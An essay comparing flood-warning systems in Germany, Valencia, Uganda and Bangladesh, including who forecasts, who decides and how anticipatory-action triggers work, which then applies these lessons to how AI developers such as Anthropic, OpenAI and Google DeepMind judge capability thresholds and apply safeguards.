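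The forecasts therefore showed several days ahead that serious flooding was likely somewhere in the region, but not which valleys would suffer most or how high the Ahr would rise. *Meteorological and Hydrological Data as a Basis for Issuing Flood Warnings* (Reinert, Klopries and Schüttrumpf, 2025) reviews the weather and river data behind the warnings in the two worst-hit states.

The district of Ahrweiler was responsible for evacuating people. It ordered an evacuation late in the evening of July 14, when the flood was already moving down the valley. Prosecutors in Koblenz spent more than two and a half years investigating whether the head of the district, Jürgen Pföhler, and a member of its crisis team were guilty of negligent homicide. Pföhler denied the allegations. The prosecutors closed the case in April 2024 because they had not found sufficient grounds for suspicion against either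 of them (The Local, *German prosecutors drop investigation into unforeseeable flood disaster*, 2024).

While the criminal investigation looked at the district, a committee of the state parliament had to establish which forecasts were available from July 10 to 13 and what both state and local authorities did with them. Its final report runs to 2,100 pages (German Committee for Disaster Reduction, DKKV, 2024). According to Aussiedlerbote's *Investigation committee Ahr flood approves final report*, the members wrote most of it by consensus, but the governing coalition added a joint statement and three opposition groups each added a minority report. The opposition groups demanded the resignations of the environment ministry's state secretary and the president of the state's supervisory directorate.

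So the committee could agree on most of what had happened and still disagree about who should answer for it, partly because so many bodies were involved. DKKV has announced a book of expert reports prepared for the inquiry, which reconstructs the actions of the district's technical operations managers, its administrative staff, the people with overall responsibility and the state directorate. Any of these people could have thought that somebody else was better placed to raise the alarm.

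### Valencia, 2024

The flood in the Spanish province of Valencia on October 29, 2024, left a much clearer record of who sent which message when. Nine days earlier, AEMET, the national weather agency, had mentioned the storm, though with high uncertainty. It expected a *dana*, a pool of cold air high in the atmosphere that has broken away from the main flow and can cause torrential rain along the Mediterranean coast. On October 25 the agency still didn't know where the most rain would fall. By October 27 it thought parts of Valencia and Murcia would probably get more than 150 millimeters in a day. AEMET's *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024) sets out the whole sequence.

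AEMET forecasts rain, while a separate body, the Júcar river authority, measures the flow of the area's rivers and ravines. The regional government decides whether to alert the public. In a press note after the flood, the river authority (Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar, 2024) explained that it monitors flows so that emergency authorities can use the data, along with AEMET's forecasts, to assess the effects on the ground and decide what to do. By this account, regional officials had to predict the flooding themselves from a rain forecast and gauge readings. In the United States, a river forecast center would have given them a forecast of how high the river would rise and when.

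Most of the deadly water came down the Poyo, a ravine that runs from the hills around Chiva to the crowded suburbs south of Valencia. The environment ministry, MITECO (2024), compiled a log of the day's official messages. *La jutgessa de la dana incorpora a la causa missatges* (2026), a report by the regional broadcaster À Punt, quotes radio recordings of local police in Riba-roja, a town near the ravine. The Olive Press (2024), an English-language newspaper in Spain, gives the regional government's version of the afternoon. *La alcaldesa de Catarroja acredita ante la jueza que alertó del peligro* (Marco, 2026), published by elDiario.es, describes a warning from one of the suburbs' councils.

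| Time on October 29 | Who | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | AEMET | Issued a red rain warning, the highest level, for the southern coast | AEMET |
| 9:41 a.m. | AEMET | Issued red warnings for the northern coast and the northern interior, valid until 6 p.m. | AEMET |
| 12:02 p.m. | Riba-roja police | Reported by radio that the Poyo was full from bank to bank | À Punt |
| 12:07 p.m. | River authority | Emailed the region that the Poyo was carrying 264 cubic meters a second and rising | MITECO |
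| 4:13 to 6:43 p.m. | River authority | Sent no updates, according to the regional government | The Olive Press |
| 6:43 p.m. | River authority | Emailed that the flood was speeding up very fast; the flow had reached 1,686 cubic meters a second | The Olive Press |
| 7:05 p.m. | Catarroja council | Told residents on Instagram not to go out or take the car | Marco |
| About 8 p.m. | Regional government | Sent an alert to mobile phones | The Olive Press |

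More than twelve hours passed between the first red warning and the phone alert. El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA eleva el recuento de víctimas mortales* (2026) reports that two years later the investigating judge had counted 234 deaths, with five more cases under review.

The rain warnings were correct but contained less information than officials needed. The red warnings were for 180 millimeters in twelve hours, and AEMET's station at Turís recorded 720, four times as much. AEMET's scale has no color above red for a storm like that. The next-highest twelve-hour total at an AEMET station was 217 millimeters, at Utiel, so the forecast was fairly good for most places but far too low for the worst one.

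Rivers can also keep rising after the rain eases. AEMET's red warning for the northern interior expired at 6 p.m., and the agency lowered the level there to orange. At 6:43 p.m. the river authority reported a flow in the Poyo more than six times as large as at noon. Someone following only the rain warnings would have thought the danger inland was easing. At midday, the Riba-roja police had already remarked that it hadn't rained there for over an hour and that the water must be coming from Chiva.

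The two governments disagree about what the region could have known. The regional government accused the river authority of erasing data to hide what it knew about the flow, and said that no message had warned of "dangerous consequences". It also argued that the emails hadn't warned of a real risk of overflow, and that emergency staff couldn't be expected to work out the flow in the ravine from a rain gauge in Chiva (Bartual Bardisa, 2024, *The Generalitat maintains that the emails sent by the CHJ*). Spain's interior minister replied that the two sides had been in direct contact and that there had been no information gap. According to Crónica Económica's *Caso DANA la jueza se interesa por la actuación de la CHJ*, the judge has asked the river authority for the flow figures from 4:13 to 6:42 p.m. and for details of how it passed them on.

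The region's argument about the two and a half hours has some merit. The river authority's own note describes a "first" rise at around 12:30, which suggests that the flow eased before the much larger surge. Regional officials who saw it ease might have concluded that the worst was over, and the silence would have reinforced that belief. Gauge readings can't rule out a second crest, but a river forecast might have predicted one.

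But email wasn't the region's only source of information. Its own emergency service handled about thirty alerts about flooding in Chiva in barely an hour, starting when the region's emergency committee met that afternoon, according to messages that the judge added to the case (Marco, 2026, *Emergencias tramitó un aluvión de avisos de la cabecera del barranco*). The 6:43 p.m. email was also hard to misread, yet the phone alert went out more than an hour later. That delay alone could have used up most of the time a household needs to carry its belongings upstairs.

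### The court case

The criminal investigation in Valencia is largely about whose job it was to act. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in Catarroja, is investigating possible negligent homicide and injury. The suspects are Salomé Pradas, who headed the regional department in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, a senior official under her. By the end of November 2026 the case had not come to trial, and the judge was still adding evidence, including the Riba-roja recordings.

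She had also wanted to investigate the region's former president, Carlos Mazón, who resigned in November 2025. Mazón had spent several hours of that afternoon at lunch with a journalist, according to Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026). In March 2026 five judges of the regional high court unanimously refused. According to Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón*, they held that the law gives sole command of an emergency to the head of the department, in this case Pradas, and that the president acquires a specific duty to act only by declaring a catastrophic emergency, which Mazón never did. The court later dismissed appeals against the decision.

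In September the investigating judge wrote that Mazón's defense incriminated Pradas (Diari La Veu, *DANA*, 2026). Days later she criticized Pradas for evading responsibility for watching the ravine (Marco, *La jueza de la dana reprocha a Pradas la "elusión de responsabilidades"*, 2026). She then extended the investigation by six months. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October she found "clear signs" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in the La Torre district, and that she criticized their ignorance of their own powers and the wording of the phone alert. These are an investigating judge's findings, and neither Pradas nor Argüeso has been convicted.

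### Does separating the jobs help?

In the Ahr valley and in Valencia, different bodies held the forecast, the readings and the power to warn, and nobody used that power for hours. Critics say this arrangement spreads responsibility too thin. A body that can do its duty by sending a message has little reason to check whether anyone has understood it or acted on it. In Valencia, the river authority could say that it had sent its data, the region could say that the data came with no warning, and Mazón could say that the law put someone else in command. Each of these defenses may be sound on its own terms, but the ravine still filled without anyone raising an alarm.

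The argument for separating forecasting from evacuation decisions is that a forecaster responsible for both has reasons to distort the forecast. After a couple of needless evacuations, the forecaster has a reason to lower the next 30 percent chance of flooding to 15. After a missed flood, the forecaster may be tempted to predict disaster from every heavy shower. Either way, the forecasts lose their calibration, and people who use them can no longer tell how much is forecast and how much is caution. AEMET could issue a red warning at 7:36 a.m. without having to close any roads, which probably made it easier to be prompt.

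Separation also leaves a record that helps people tell a bad forecast from a failure to act on a good one. In Valencia, a court can compare AEMET's warning times with the river authority's emails and the region's alert.

The three floods can't settle the argument, because they were chosen for having gone wrong. When a forecaster phones a mayor and the mayor evacuates a campsite, parliament doesn't publish a 2,100-page report on it, so successes like that are harder to find. A fair test would compare failures over many floods between services that separate the two jobs and services that combine them.

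Even so, the three cases suggest that the problem lies more in how the forecast is handed over than in separating forecasting from warning. In Grand Forks the jobs were separate on paper, but the town received the forecast in a form that left it almost nothing to decide. In Valencia the right office received the figure of 264 cubic meters a second at noon, but without an explanation of what that flow meant for the towns downstream, and nobody knew that it was their job to work this out. England partly addresses this problem by having separate duty officers for forecasting and for warning.

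An AI company that does all of these jobs itself is less likely to have an email lost between agencies, but it is more tempted than a flood forecaster to skew the numbers.

### Warning about consequences

Weather services have tried to improve the handover by changing what a warning describes. A traditional warning gives a physical quantity, such as 180 millimeters of rain in twelve hours. An impact-based warning describes the likely effects of the rain and may include safety advice. It might say that the ravine may overflow into certain streets by evening and that people should stay out of underground garages. The World Meteorological Organization has encouraged its members to adopt impact-based warnings.

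Since 2011, Britain's Met Office has chosen the color of its warnings by combining how likely the effects are with how severe they would be. Red requires both a high likelihood and a severe impact. Yellow can mean that minor disruption is likely, or that something much worse is possible but unlikely. This lets the Met Office warn early of an improbable disaster, but people have to read the text of a yellow warning to find out which situation they are in.

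In Valencia, a warning that described impacts would have told people that water was arriving in places where it wasn't raining. To write it, someone would have had to combine the rain forecast, the gauge readings and a map of the suburbs. The region and the river authority each now say that this was the other's job. A service that promises to describe impacts has to assign that job in advance.

But describing a flood's likely effects makes it less clear where forecasting ends and deciding begins. A forecaster who writes that lives are at risk in Paiporta, one of the suburbs beside the ravine, has all but told the authorities to act, and if they don't, both will share the blame. Such warnings are also harder to check afterward. Anyone can compare a forecast of 180 millimeters with a rain gauge, but if a warning persuades people to leave their garages and nobody drowns, the result looks like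 a false alarm. A service can limit the problem by publishing the rain or river forecast alongside the description of its effects, so that people can still check the part a gauge can measure.

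## Can action be tied to a forecast in advance?

At noon on the day of the Valencia flood, regional officials had a figure for the flow in the Poyo ravine, but nobody had decided in advance what they had to do at a flow like that. Some humanitarian agencies agree before the flood season on a river level, a probability of reaching it, a list of actions and a sum of money. When a forecast reaches the agreed probability, a fund releases the money and the work starts. Agencies call this forecast-based financing or anticipatory action.

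Forecast-based financing is an if-then commitment whose "if" is a forecast. The forecaster still supplies only the forecast, and the people who will act on it have already decided what they will do. Anticipation Hub's *Red Cross Red Crescent FbF Practitioners Manual*, the Red Cross's own guidance, describes the aim as a system in which, once a forecast reaches the trigger, "ideally there are no more decisions to take". A service can therefore keep forecasting separate from deciding without leaving the decision to whoever is on duty when the forecast arrives. A national Red Cross society takes about a year and a half to two years to set up such a system, and most of that work goes into the trigger and the accompanying plan.

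### Setting a trigger

In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) developed a method for the Uganda Red Cross in northeastern Uganda. The area is swampy farmland with no local flood forecasts and only one river gauge with usable records. They used the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European model that produces a daily ensemble of river forecasts for the whole world.

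The team first had to choose a danger level, the flow above which people suffer losses they could have avoided. Nobody had measured how much damage each flow did, so the team collected dates of past floods from disaster records and 3,726 newspaper articles and compared them with the modeled river. They chose the 95th percentile by eye, a flow that the river exceeds on 5 percent of days. The modeled river passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, all years with reported floods, and stayed below it in 2013 and 2014, which had none. With a level below the 93rd percentile, years without disasters counted as flood years, and with one above the 99th, hardly any years counted. The team used a percentile because nobody had calibrated the model to these rivers, and an uncalibrated model can be right about which days have unusually high flow but wrong about the actual flow.

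They then matched the forecast to what the Red Cross could do:

| Action | Time needed | How long it helps afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Bag food and move it to storage on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

The forecast must give enough lead time to complete the action, so a four-day forecast is no use for a seven-day job. How long the action stays useful affects what counts as a false alarm. If a flood forecast for Tuesday comes the following Sunday, the forecast was wrong, but a trench dug for Tuesday still drains the water. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore counted an action as a hit if a flood came at any time while the action was still useful. They also ruled out repeating the action during that period.

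The last choice was the forecast probability that would trigger action. Local disaster managers considered what would happen if they acted and a flood came, if they failed to act before a flood, and if they acted and no flood came, which humanitarian workers call acting in vain. Each manager estimated how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain, and for the three actions above they agreed on about half. About a quarter of the managers would not accept even one needless evacuation, so the team dropped evacuation from the list.

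With that ceiling fixed, the team tested triggers of 30, 50 and 70 percent on 2,014 days of forecasts and gauge readings. Because the record was short, they drew 10,000 artificial records from it, in blocks of 60 days, to see how much the result depended on luck. More than half of the actions were in vain in 24 percent of these records with the 30 percent trigger, 19 percent with the 50 and 18 percent with the 70. The rule therefore had roughly a one-in-five chance of breaking the managers' ceiling in the long run, and a much stricter trigger hardly reduced that chance. The original record contained too few floods to show whether the forecasts were calibrated.

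A ceiling on acting in vain is also a looser test than the cost-loss rule. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated, and half of those that trigger action give a 30 percent chance of flooding while the other half give 90 percent. Overall, 40 percent of the actions will be in vain, which is below the ceiling. But 70 percent of the actions taken at 30 percent will be in vain, and if acting costs half of what it saves, those actions lose money on average. An agency that knows its costs would do better to use them to set the trigger, and use the ceiling to check whether its staff and donors will accept the result. The 50 percent ceiling may not have meant much anyway because, as the researchers pointed out, people often say 50 percent when they aren't sure of the answer.

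In November 2015 a forecast reached the trigger for the first time. The Red Cross handed out purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags, and the region later reported flooding.

### Paying for false alarms beforehand

Officials are normally blamed for ordering a needless evacuation. But a manager who spends money on soap and trenches for a flood that never comes has followed a rule, and the donors knew this would sometimes happen. The budget includes the cost of acting in vain from the start, and agencies can do a good deal to keep that cost low.

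One way to tie action to a forecast in advance is to choose actions that do some good even if the flood doesn't come. A poor household that receives cash before a false alarm can still spend it on food. Another way is to act in two stages, with an early trigger for cheap preparations and a later one for the expensive work. River forecast centers do something similar when they add a night shift long before anyone warns the public.

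The budgets follow these stages. According to PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols*, a Red Cross plan covers events that happen about once every five years and has separate sums for yearly readiness, stocks of supplies and early action. The money for early action becomes available only when a forecast reaches the trigger. One river-flood plan funded by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) has 205,762 Swiss francs for readiness, 280,872 for stocks and 463,363 for action, according to IFRC's *Cameroon* (2026). Slightly more than half of that budget therefore pays for preparation that has to happen whether or not a flood comes.

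A plan also needs a way to stop an operation that has begun. IFRC explains that in Cameroon, the national Red Cross alerts its suppliers at a first threshold and requests the money at a second. A shutdown mechanism ends the operation if the danger subsides.

### Bangladesh, July 2020

On June 26, 2020, the United Nations' emergency relief coordinator approved a plan for monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), set aside $5.34 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund for five districts. It had two triggers, both for the gauge at Bahadurabad, near the point where the river enters the country's floodplain:

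| | Readiness trigger | Activation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | GloFAS or a longer-range national forecast, as a probability | National flood center's model, as a single line |
| Lead time | 10 days | 5 days |
| Condition | Flow more than 50% likely to pass 100,000 cubic meters a second over three days | Level forecast to pass 20.35 meters, which is 0.85 meters above the official danger level |
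| What agencies then do | Choose households, check their mobile-money accounts, move supplies out of warehouses | Send cash and hand out livestock feed, storage drums and hygiene kits |
| Date reached | July 4 | July 11 |

A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and announced by email and WhatsApp when one reached a trigger. The fund then had to send approval letters it had written in advance. The UN's senior official in the country could call a meeting to coordinate the work, but the plan had no step for reconsidering whether to act.

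The 0.85-meter trigger came from asking people when they leave home. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains that villagers leave when water reaches the floor of the house, at about 1 meter above the danger level. Water gets that high once in ten years. The five-day forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimeters, so the designers set the trigger 15 centimeters lower. Grand Forks had also added a margin to a single line to allow for uncertainty. The margin in Bangladesh was based on measured errors, although it covered only the smaller ones.

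The two triggers didn't fit together well. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data tested them on past floods, both separately and as a pair, and the agencies revised the thresholds in response. Hassan reports how the pair would have performed from 1987 until the pilot:

| | Activation level reached | Activation level not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness trigger reached | 1988, 2019 | 1995, 2003, 2004 |
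| Readiness trigger not reached | 2013, 2016, 2017 | All other years |

Three of the five readiness alarms would have been false, which is tolerable when readiness means phoning people and moving boxes. The three misses are more serious. The plan let the agencies activate without a readiness stage, but the Red Cross needed the full ten days to choose households, so its part of the work would not have gone ahead in any of those three years.

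On July 4, 2020, GloFAS showed that the river was likely to pass the readiness threshold in the middle of the month. The national five-day forecast issued that day showed the water falling. Both could be right, because the flood was more than five days away, but someone with only the shorter forecast would have seen no reason to prepare. The World Food Programme's *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities* says that the fund immediately released $5.2 million. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating the Bangladesh floods in 2020* (2021), which covers the Food and Agriculture Organization's part in the response, gives the sum as $2.8 million in four hours. Hassan describes the allocation as the fund's fastest ever.

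On July 11 the five-day forecast showed the river passing 20.35 meters on July 15. The river passed that level a day early, on July 14, and peaked on July 16. WFP sent the first cash on July 14, which was only just in time judging by the river gauge. But the water took days to spread, and households received their cash an average of seven days before the flood peaked where they lived. The last payments went out on July 30, after the flood had peaked in many villages. After the severe flood of 2019, by comparison, cash from the same fund had reached households 100 days after the peak.

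An earlier flood that summer fell outside the rule. According to the University of Reading, GloFAS was predicting an extreme flood by June 19, a week before the UN approved the plan. The river passed 20.35 meters on June 29 and stayed above that level for 39 hours. Hassan says the flood didn't qualify because the activation trigger required a forecast of 72 hours above the threshold. However, the approved plan states a three-day condition only for the readiness trigger, so people had to interpret the rule just three days after its approval.

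The team had to use judgment again in July, because a five-day forecast can't show whether a river will stay high for three days starting on the fourth day. They consulted longer forecasts before declaring the activation. The arrangement was still in use in July 2024, when forecasts reached the triggers again and agencies acted four days ahead of the flood, according to ReliefWeb.

### What did the early cash achieve?

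Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, studied the households that WFP paid. Each received 4,500 taka (about $53), roughly two weeks' spending on food. To move quickly, WFP used a single mobile-money company, bKash. WFP had targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by telephone, but it paid only 23,434 because the others did not have a working bKash account that it could verify.

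That bottleneck gave the researchers a comparison group. Households without a working account were on the same lists of poor families as those with one, and often lived in the same villages. Accounts stop working for ordinary reasons, such as a new SIM card, a mistyped PIN or six months without use, so having one has little to do with how well a family would cope with a flood. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, the researchers telephoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for cash and 2,235 that it hadn't. They surveyed a smaller sample at five months.

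| Outcome | Without the cash | Difference with the cash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 18 points lower |
| Household did something to prepare | 53% | 6 points higher |
| Household moved livestock to safety | 17% | 4 points higher |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | 4 points higher |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 higher |

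Most of these effects are modest. The large one is a 62 percent reduction in going without food, based on what 1,441 households remembered five months later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 36 percent. It is more certain that the cash reduced hunger than by how much. After five months, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared as the other households recovered, although adults who had received the cash were eating better.

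WFP didn't assign the cash at random, and the researchers had no information on income or wealth from before the flood. Recipients had slightly more schooling than the comparison group. Among people with no schooling, the gains in welfare remained, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being warned. People may have taken a sudden payment as a sign that a flood was coming, and only 60 percent of the comparison group remembered receiving any warning.

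The study's biggest limitation for anyone deciding whether to rely on forecasts is that it compares early cash with no cash. It doesn't compare cash sent on a forecast with cash sent a few days after the water arrives, which would need no forecast and would go only to places that had flooded. Among households paid on July 14, those with more days before their local peak did slightly better on children's meals and life satisfaction, but these results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. There is good evidence that $53 in July helped families who would otherwise have waited until autumn for aid. It is still unclear how much of the benefit came from the forecast and how much from having the money and the lists ready.

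### When triggers fail

Bangladesh has large, slow rivers and an unusually good forecasting record, so it is a favorable case for the method. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a simpler kind of plan that national Red Cross societies have used since 2022 for floods, heat and cold. By June 2025, IFRC had approved 21 of these plans and societies had activated five. The predicted event happened in three cases (a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece) but not in Nepal or Djibouti.

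Two of the five activations were in vain, which is within the half that Uganda's managers said they could accept, though five cases are too few to establish a rate. Late activation may be the worse problem. In two of the three cases where the event came, the activation happened much closer to it than planned, and the societies lost time they had counted on for protecting people. In Djibouti, where the flood never came, IFRC's money arrived seven days after the society announced the activation. Staff had started work the day after the announcement, using the society's own funds.

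In Pakistan in 2025, the rule itself was an obstacle. The Red Crescent monitored the thresholds in its simple flood plan for the Kabul River basin throughout the monsoon. They were never met, partly because the worst damage in the region came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the areas the plan covered. A fuller plan for other rivers did reach its triggers, on August 29 and 31, but it hadn't received final approval, so IFRC's fund couldn't pay. German donors covered the cost instead.

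Limits on payouts can also bring back the discretion that a trigger is supposed to remove, because if a fund pays only once, somebody has to judge whether to spend the money on the current flood. Anticipation Hub's *Zambia's early action protocols in practice* describes a flood for which the trigger was reached while the Zambia Red Cross expected a worse one later in the season. IFRC's fund would pay only once per season, so the society chose to save that money for the bigger flood, and a partner, the Netherlands Red Cross, paid for the smaller one. The Bangladesh plan had a similar limit of one guaranteed payout in two years.

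The Colombian Red Cross had a different problem with its plan for people fleeing armed conflict. Some of the plan's triggers depend on official documents, such as the minutes of a government committee, and pressure from armed groups sometimes delays or suppresses those documents. A trigger is of little use if people who don't want anyone to act can withhold the information it depends on.

Experiences like these have led IFRC toward more flexibility. Its review recommends that its guidance specify whether a society may activate a plan when the formal trigger has not been met, who could authorize this, and what information they would need. Officials who are allowed to depart from the rule might start to hesitate again, as they did in Valencia. Allowing exceptions only for acting early would reduce that risk, because nobody could use them to ignore a trigger that a forecast had reached. Anyone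 who used an exception could also record why, as the Environment Agency's duty officers do when they depart from a cost-loss calculation.

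## How do AI developers judge that a threshold is crossed?

In Bangladesh, anyone who read the five-day forecast could see whether it had reached 20.35 meters. An AI developer's threshold is a description of a capability, such as being able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon, and no test directly measures whether a model has reached it. People at the company have to judge that from test scores, laboratory studies and other evidence. They also have to decide what to do when the evidence doesn't settle the question, as has happened repeatedly since 2025.

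### Who tests, who drafts and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research, especially research on AI.

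Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report. Its experts assess the models, using the company's tests and sometimes those of outsiders, and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. Then it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about developing or deploying the models. Afterward they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the board's members. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

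On a large American river, a local office must use the forecast center's numbers even if it disagrees with them. Anthropic has no such rule, so the people who decide what to do also make the final assessment. Its policy has other checks, such as giving the full report to at least 200 employees. It also requires an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company to see the private version and publish comments on it if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

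Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, staff run tests that are quick to repeat. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the results, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the final decision, which a board committee can review. Different people therefore make the judgment and the decision, but all of them except the board committee work for OpenAI.

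Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its 2025 framework, the company also sets a lower alert threshold on its early-warning tests. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company then draws up a response plan for internal councils to review. The alert threshold is a buffer that includes a rough forecast, with a time horizon (the gap between two rounds of tests) but no stated probability.

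### A buffer measured in computing power

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tried to guarantee lead time. Its warning tests were meant to be triggered well before a model reached the dangerous level, with a gap equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example from the current policy, a developer that uses three times as much computing power with algorithms three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. The 2023 policy also called for new tests after every fourfold increase, so that a model just below the warning level in one round of tests couldn't reach the dangerous level before the next.

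The lead time from a sixfold buffer depends on how fast the company's effective compute grows. If it grows ninefold a year, the buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress doubles in speed, so that a year brings two years' worth of growth, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the buffer lasts about five months. The company therefore has the least lead time when its models are improving fastest, which is also when it would most need time to prepare its safeguards.

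The buffer also requires a forecast, because a developer can't know that a warning test leaves a sixfold margin without predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that in one domain it hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

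The Bangladesh trigger also had a margin, but its designers could base the size on the five-day forecast's past errors. Anthropic had chosen the size of its buffer before it had any such record. The October 2024 revision also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to give staff time to draw out a model's best performance. That probably made each test more accurate, but it also left models more time to improve between tests, while the company couldn't say how much warning the tests provided.

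### Safeguards without a verdict

By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections, known as ASL-2, if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed stricter protections, known as ASL-3. The rule didn't give a figure for how far away was far enough.

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used those protections. They included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also said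 it had not determined that the model had crossed that threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level, which it described as a precaution. It also said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was how it defined the threshold.

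Google DeepMind's alert thresholds lead to a milder response. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one kind of help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, much as a forecast center might add a night shift. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false, and users of the model don't notice them. Anthropic and OpenAI went further and changed how their products worked, which is closer to issuing a public warning.

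Anthropic (2026) later wrote, in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, that its biology test results were in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

A hypothetical example shows how a test can lose its value in this way. Suppose staff think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that any model with the ability will pass the test. If only 20 percent of models without the ability would also pass, a pass raises the chance to 36 percent and a fail lowers it to zero. A few years later, models' general knowledge of biology has improved so much that 90 percent of those without the ability pass too. A pass now raises the chance only from 10 percent to 11.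 Because almost every model passes, a pass is little evidence of danger and the test rarely provides reassurance.

Better evidence takes a long time to collect. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to study the biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. A flood service would have the same problem if reading a gauge took longer than the flood lasted.

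### What probability does "cannot rule it out" imply?

If a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold, people will assume the developer thinks this is likely. But a developer that says it can't rule out a crossing is claiming only that the chance isn't negligible. If it applies safeguards on that basis, it is acting on a very low trigger probability, which it hasn't stated.

Suppose a company would announce a crossing if its experts thought the chance was above 50 percent, and would apply safeguards unless they thought it was below 5 percent. Both cutoffs are invented, since no developer has published its own:

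| Experts' estimate that the model has crossed | Public verdict | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not crossed | No |
| 8% | Can't rule it out | Yes |
| 45% | Can't rule it out | Yes |
| 70% | Crossed | Yes |

The company's customers are equally well protected whether the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 8 percent or 45 percent. But a government deciding whether to prepare for AI-assisted bioterrorism would want to know which it was, and so would another developer with a similar model and no safeguards.

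Under the cost-loss rule, acting on a low probability makes sense here. Anthropic has said it put the ASL-3 protections in place at a reasonable cost to the company. If such protections cost $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion catastrophe, they would be worth having whenever the probability of that catastrophe was above 1 percent. A company that waited until it was confident the threshold had been crossed would make the same mistake as the shopkeeper who leaves the stock on the ground floor until a flood is more likely than not.

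The approach also reduces some of the pressure on the people making the judgment. If the ASL-3 protections had depended on a finding that Opus 4 was dangerous, employees who wanted to launch it on time would have had a reason to argue that it wasn't. Because the protections applied either way, nobody had much to gain from winning that argument.

If a company doesn't state its trigger probability, that probability can change without anyone noticing. Safeguards against a well-funded state would cost far more than classifiers, so the cost-loss rule justifies waiting for stronger evidence before adopting them. A company might reasonably act on a 5 percent chance at one threshold and require 40 percent at another. But a company that didn't want to pay for the safeguards would do the same, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason it had.

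When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a crossed threshold, nobody can check the statement afterward, because it is consistent with any outcome, however many times the developer repeats it. By contrast, anyone can compare a long run of forecasts of a 30 percent chance of flooding with the floods that followed. The statement also depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model, because a developer with poor tests can rule out very little. Once the tests can't rule out a crossed threshold for one model, the same statement applies to every later model that is at least as capable.

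### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026 the ambiguity seen in biology also arose in AI research. Since March 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold in this area had been the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and its higher one had been a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On February 10 the company stated that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

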